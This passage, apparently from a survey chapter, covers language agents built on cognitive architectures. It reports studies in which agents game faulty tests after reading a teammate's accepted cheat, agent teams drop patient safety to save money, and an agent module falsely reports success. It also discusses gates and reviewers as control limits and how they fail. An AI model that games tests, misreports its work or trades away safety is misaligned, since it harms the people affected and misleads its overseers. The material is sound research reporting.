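
Most of CogRec's ability evidently comes from the model, since Soar added only about two percentage points to what the model achieved by itself. The comparison with Soar alone is unfair, because that version had few rules and could not learn. Soar may have contributed more to control. As CogRec learned, it queried the model less and less, so more of its decisions came from rules that people could read. With chunking switched off, it kept querying the model at the same rate, and its accuracy fell close to the model's own.

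In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) give the missing check a larger role in their design for a kitchen robot. A Soar agent would compare a language model's answers with its own knowledge of the kitchen, and could ask its owner before acting. They had built little of this, but they tested whether ChatGPT could identify cupboards and drawers from descriptions. They used ten phrases and described the kitchen in eight formats, and ChatGPT got 55 of the 80 answers right. Two of the formats gave coordinates without specifying which direction was left, so some of the errors were largely due to missing information.

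The hardest phrase was "the second cabinet to the left of the microwave", which ChatGPT got right only twice in eight attempts. Five times it chose cabinet 8, which is to the right of the microwave. The agent could easily have caught this error, because its map shows cabinet 14 immediately to the left of the microwave and cabinet 7, the correct answer, to the left of that. But if the agent can work this out from its map, it doesn't need to ask ChatGPT for the answer. Lindes and Skiker therefore suggest that the model should only translate the phrase into operations, such as "start at the microwave and go left twice", and that the agent should carry them out. The agent would then count correctly, but it would still go to the wrong cabinet if the model translated "left" as "right".

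A stricter check is to run what the model has written. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, had language models write complete sets of Soar rules for 100 puzzles about measuring out water with unmarked jugs. The model writes the rules, and Soar runs them. A second use of the model, the "critic", then reads the record of the run and suggests improvements for the next attempt. These are the results with Alibaba's model Qwen:

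| Source of the rules | Puzzles solved | Average decisions per solution |
|---|---|---|
| A person, without optimising them | 84% | 27,019 |
| Qwen, given one example | 66% | 20,670 |
| Qwen, with Soar's feedback and the critic | 91% | 15.8 |

The shortest possible solutions averaged about 8 decisions, so the improved rules were efficient. Google's Gemini did nearly as well, with 86% of puzzles solved. Removing the critic lowered the success rate by 23 percentage points. The hand-written rules were slow but solved every easy and medium puzzle, while the models' rules failed on 4% of the easy ones and 8% of the medium ones.

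Running the rules shows only whether they pass the test people chose, in this case whether a jug ended up with the right amount of water. A delivery robot's rules might pass a test of whether the parcel arrived and still send the robot through an operating theatre. People therefore have to read the rules as well, and with older language models they also had to repair them. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to translate a simple counting program between the two architectures. The initial rate of syntax errors was 67% in one direction and 72% in the other. All the translations eventually worked, but only after people helped correct them, and there were only six attempts in each direction.

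### When the language model makes the decisions

A *language agent* is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to decide what to do, and acts on the answers. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a framework for such agents called CoALA. The framework is based on a resemblance between language models and production systems. A production rule replaces one string of symbols with another, and a language model can be seen as replacing a text X with X followed by a continuation Y, drawn with probability P(Y | X). Cognitive architectures had turned sets of production rules into agents, so Sumers and colleagues suggested that similar structures could do the same for language models.

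CoALA and Soar both have working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory. Procedural memory differs most between them, because a language agent's skills lie partly in code that people can read and partly in model parameters that they mostly cannot. A CoALA agent can act on the outside world, retrieve from memory, reason by calling the model, or learn by writing to memory. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent rewrite its own procedures is much riskier than letting it store facts or experiences, because the agent could introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions.

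In a full cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. A delivery robot might retrieve a note about a flooded corridor, ask the model to suggest three routes and rate them, and choose the one rated highest. This resembles Soar's cycle, but the model supplies the options and ratings that Soar would get from rules. Three of the five early agents that Sumers and colleagues compare skip evaluation and selection, so they have no built-in step for rejecting a bad action.

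*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) describes CoALA as the standard reference on agents' memory, but criticises it for not specifying different ways of updating facts and experiences. For example, a robot should remember that a corridor is closed until newer information replaces that fact, but its memory of the conversation in which it learned this can fade. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) points out that CoALA has no formal equivalent of chunking. A language agent may save a lesson as text, but the model still has to interpret that text each time.

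In 2025 Robert Wray, James Kirk and John Laird looked for design patterns that recur in older cognitive architectures and examined how they appear in systems built on language models. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) gives two reasons to borrow such patterns deliberately. Agents that follow a known cognitive model or algorithm are easier to interpret than agents with arbitrary designs, and researchers already know a good deal about which methods suit which problems. If language models generated the designs instead, people might lose both advantages.

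### Goals in plain language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, argue that the rise of language agents makes it much less likely that people will lose control of an AGI. People give a language agent its goals in ordinary language, and the agent stores them as text that anyone can read. It then behaves as though it had beliefs and desires and made plans to suit them, so people can predict it in roughly the way they predict one another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this helps with three problems, which examples from earlier sections can illustrate:

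- *Misspecified rewards.* A designer can write "bring the parcel to the right person" and does not have to find a formula for it.
- *Mislearned goals.* The agent that ran past the coin had to work out its goal from rewards, whereas a language agent can read "collect the coin".
- *Opaque reasoning.* People can read a plan before the agent carries it out.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought these advantages should lower estimates of the risk about tenfold. They emphasised that their argument does not require language agents to have real beliefs and desires, only to behave as though they do. They also accepted that a reader has to know how an agent uses its text, since someone could build an agent that does the opposite of every task it stores.

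The weak point is the assumption that the stored text drives the behaviour. The software might never pass the text to the model, or the model might receive it and act on something else. Attacks on the underlying model could also stop the text from driving the behaviour, and a commenter on the online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay asked why there was so little discussion of them.

People can test the assumption the same way they would test a label in Soar's working memory, by changing the text and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If a robot takes the same short cut through a crowded ward whether its goal is "deliver safely" or "deliver as fast as possible", the goal is only a label that doesn't affect its choice of route.

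### An audit of 25 mechanisms

Sometimes the software does fail to pass things on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, examined an open-source agent with 25 modules around a language model. The modules had names such as "theory of mind", "causal reasoning" and "global workspace", after a theory in which the parts of a mind compete to broadcast their contents to the rest. The team asked four questions about each one:

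1. What does it compute?
2. Is this a real algorithm, a table of rules, a simpler method under a grander name, a placeholder, or a name with nothing behind it?
3. Does the result affect what the program does or returns?
4. What side effects does it have?

Language-model agents read the code and gave line numbers as evidence, so that other people could check their answers.

None of the 25 modules influenced which steps the program took. In 18 of them, the result never reached any output. Four more produced only decoration, such as a label in front of a reply, or data that nothing used. Two did real computation, but the program discarded the result or falsely reported that the action had succeeded. The last called the language model without passing on any of the seven results it had prepared.

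The team identified three kinds of idle wiring that they had not found in earlier research on unused code:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Connected but never called | A filter has links to four other modules and never calls any of them |
| Called but inert | A "broadcast" function runs but contains no instructions |
| Called but blind to content | The global workspace gives 200 different sets of contents the same "consciousness score", 0.3867 |

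Tools that look for code that never runs would miss the inert and content-blind modules, because their code does run. The filter's fault is the most worrying for safety. An emergency signal should make the filter check the agent's "constitution", but this never happened in the tests. An idle module isn't necessarily harmless either. The memory module's results were never used, but it reset a random-number generator shared by the whole program, which changed other modules' choices.

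Reading code can lead to mistakes, so the team also ran experiments on 11 of the modules and on one from a second system. Of the 61 criteria they wrote down in advance, 53 held, five failed and three gave partial or ambiguous results. No experiment overturned a conclusion the team had drawn from the code. Some of the mechanisms were worth repairing. A planner that had solved 1 of 36 tasks solved all 36 after the team fixed five faults in the code around its search procedure.

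The team did not pick this agent at random, so 18 out of 25 is not an estimate for language agents in general. Nobody measured how reliably the language-model auditors classified modules, and for 14 of the modules no experiment backs up the reading of the code. Still, the audit is a good warning about labels, because someone who read the values in those 18 modules would have learned almost nothing about what the agent would do.

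The audit also shows an advantage of designed software, since the team could trace each value through the code line by line. They estimate that an audit of this size, with a few experiments, takes an afternoon. But tracing can only establish that a goal becomes part of the language model's input, and finding out whether the goal affects the output requires experiments.

### Agents that read one another's work

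*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

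Someone checking the agents' goals would have read the rule against cheating, which was in every agent's instructions, but the text that clearly drove most agents' behaviour was a teammate's example. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code cheated anyway. A language agent has nothing like Soar's fixed order of preferences, so a person who reads its rule still cannot tell how much weight the rule will have against everything else in its context.

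The effect varied widely between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, while on another, none of 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks involved programming, and in most of the experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat.

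The information that the surrounding software passed to an agent also affected how often it cheated. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that began with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. Developers can therefore exert some control by choosing what an agent reads, even if they cannot predict exactly how it will respond.

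A goal can also have less influence on agents when they divide up the work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and it would have to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

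Teams generally gave up more safety to save money than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams, while with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was only about 1 point lower. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, on a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Someone who had tested a model alone, or in a team on one task, could not have predicted how a team would do on the other task.

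Teams were less likely to test the finished program, and agents that noticed a danger often treated dealing with it as somebody else's job. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. This advantage shrank to 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, and the pattern was weaker on the news task, so the evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap is only suggestive.

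Reviewers and group chats did not reliably help, and a written safety document had only a modest, inconsistent effect. The most reliable remedy combined the document with a lead agent that was responsible for the whole program's safety and had permission to change any part of it. These results weaken the argument from readable goals, because a team's goals can be clear even when none of its members acts on them.

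### Where control can sit

If written goals are not enough, designers can put limits elsewhere in the system. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes a standard design that separates the language model from the software that handles memory, tools and the order of steps. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, similarly distinguish a probabilistic part, concerned with what the system can compute, from a deterministic part, concerned with what it should compute. Their paper is a survey with no new experiments, but the distinction is useful for working out what each kind of limit can do:

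| Where the limit is | What it can do | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Cover situations nobody listed | Other text, or habits from training |
| A rule in the decision cycle | Remove a defined option | Wrong facts, or another way to get the same effect |
| A gate between the agent and its equipment | Block a defined command, whatever produced it | Wrong facts, or harmful use of a permitted command |
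| A second model as reviewer | Judge situations nobody defined | Mistakes that both models make |
| A person | Judge the situation and take responsibility | Lack of time, or a misleading description |

A gate, like the small program suggested earlier for limiting the delivery robot's speed, is the strongest of these for an action that people can define exactly. But a gate that blocks high speeds only when a person is near must have a way to detect people. If the language model interprets the camera images, the gate depends on the model it is supposed to limit. If the model misses 1% of people and the robot passes 500 a day, the gate will fail to protect about five of them each day.

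Designers can improve this by checking the model against a second source. Suppose they add a simple distance sensor that also misses 1% of people, and let the robot go fast only if both the model and the sensor report a clear path. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same person only once in 10,000 encounters, or about once every 20 days. Shared misses will be more frequent if the same things, such as glass doors, confuse both of them.

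Some facts can't be checked with such a sensor. Suppose the robot is allowed to take only waste to the incinerator, and the model labels a box of a patient's belongings as waste. The gate will let the robot proceed, because the command is permitted for anything labelled as waste and the rule can't check whether the label is true. A person might notice the mistake, but not if the robot sends only the message "Approve disposal of one box of waste?" A photograph of the open box would help much more.

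The definition of an action can also be too broad. A gate can easily deal with "open the cupboard", which has one main effect, but "run this program" can have almost any effect, and a gate that allows it allows nearly everything the program might do. Designers can give the model a short list of narrow actions, like Soar's operators, but the agent will then be less able to handle tasks the designers did not expect.

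Keeping a designed agent in charge gives people another chance to intervene, because the model's advice can become a rule before it affects anything. Engineers could hold back each new rule for checking, as they could with chunks, though this would cause the same delay in unfamiliar situations. The rule about lifts, for example, might look sensible until a nurse pointed out that the faster lift is for emergencies. Engineers would need to check the rule only once, whereas a language agent might give a different answer each time it faced the same choice.
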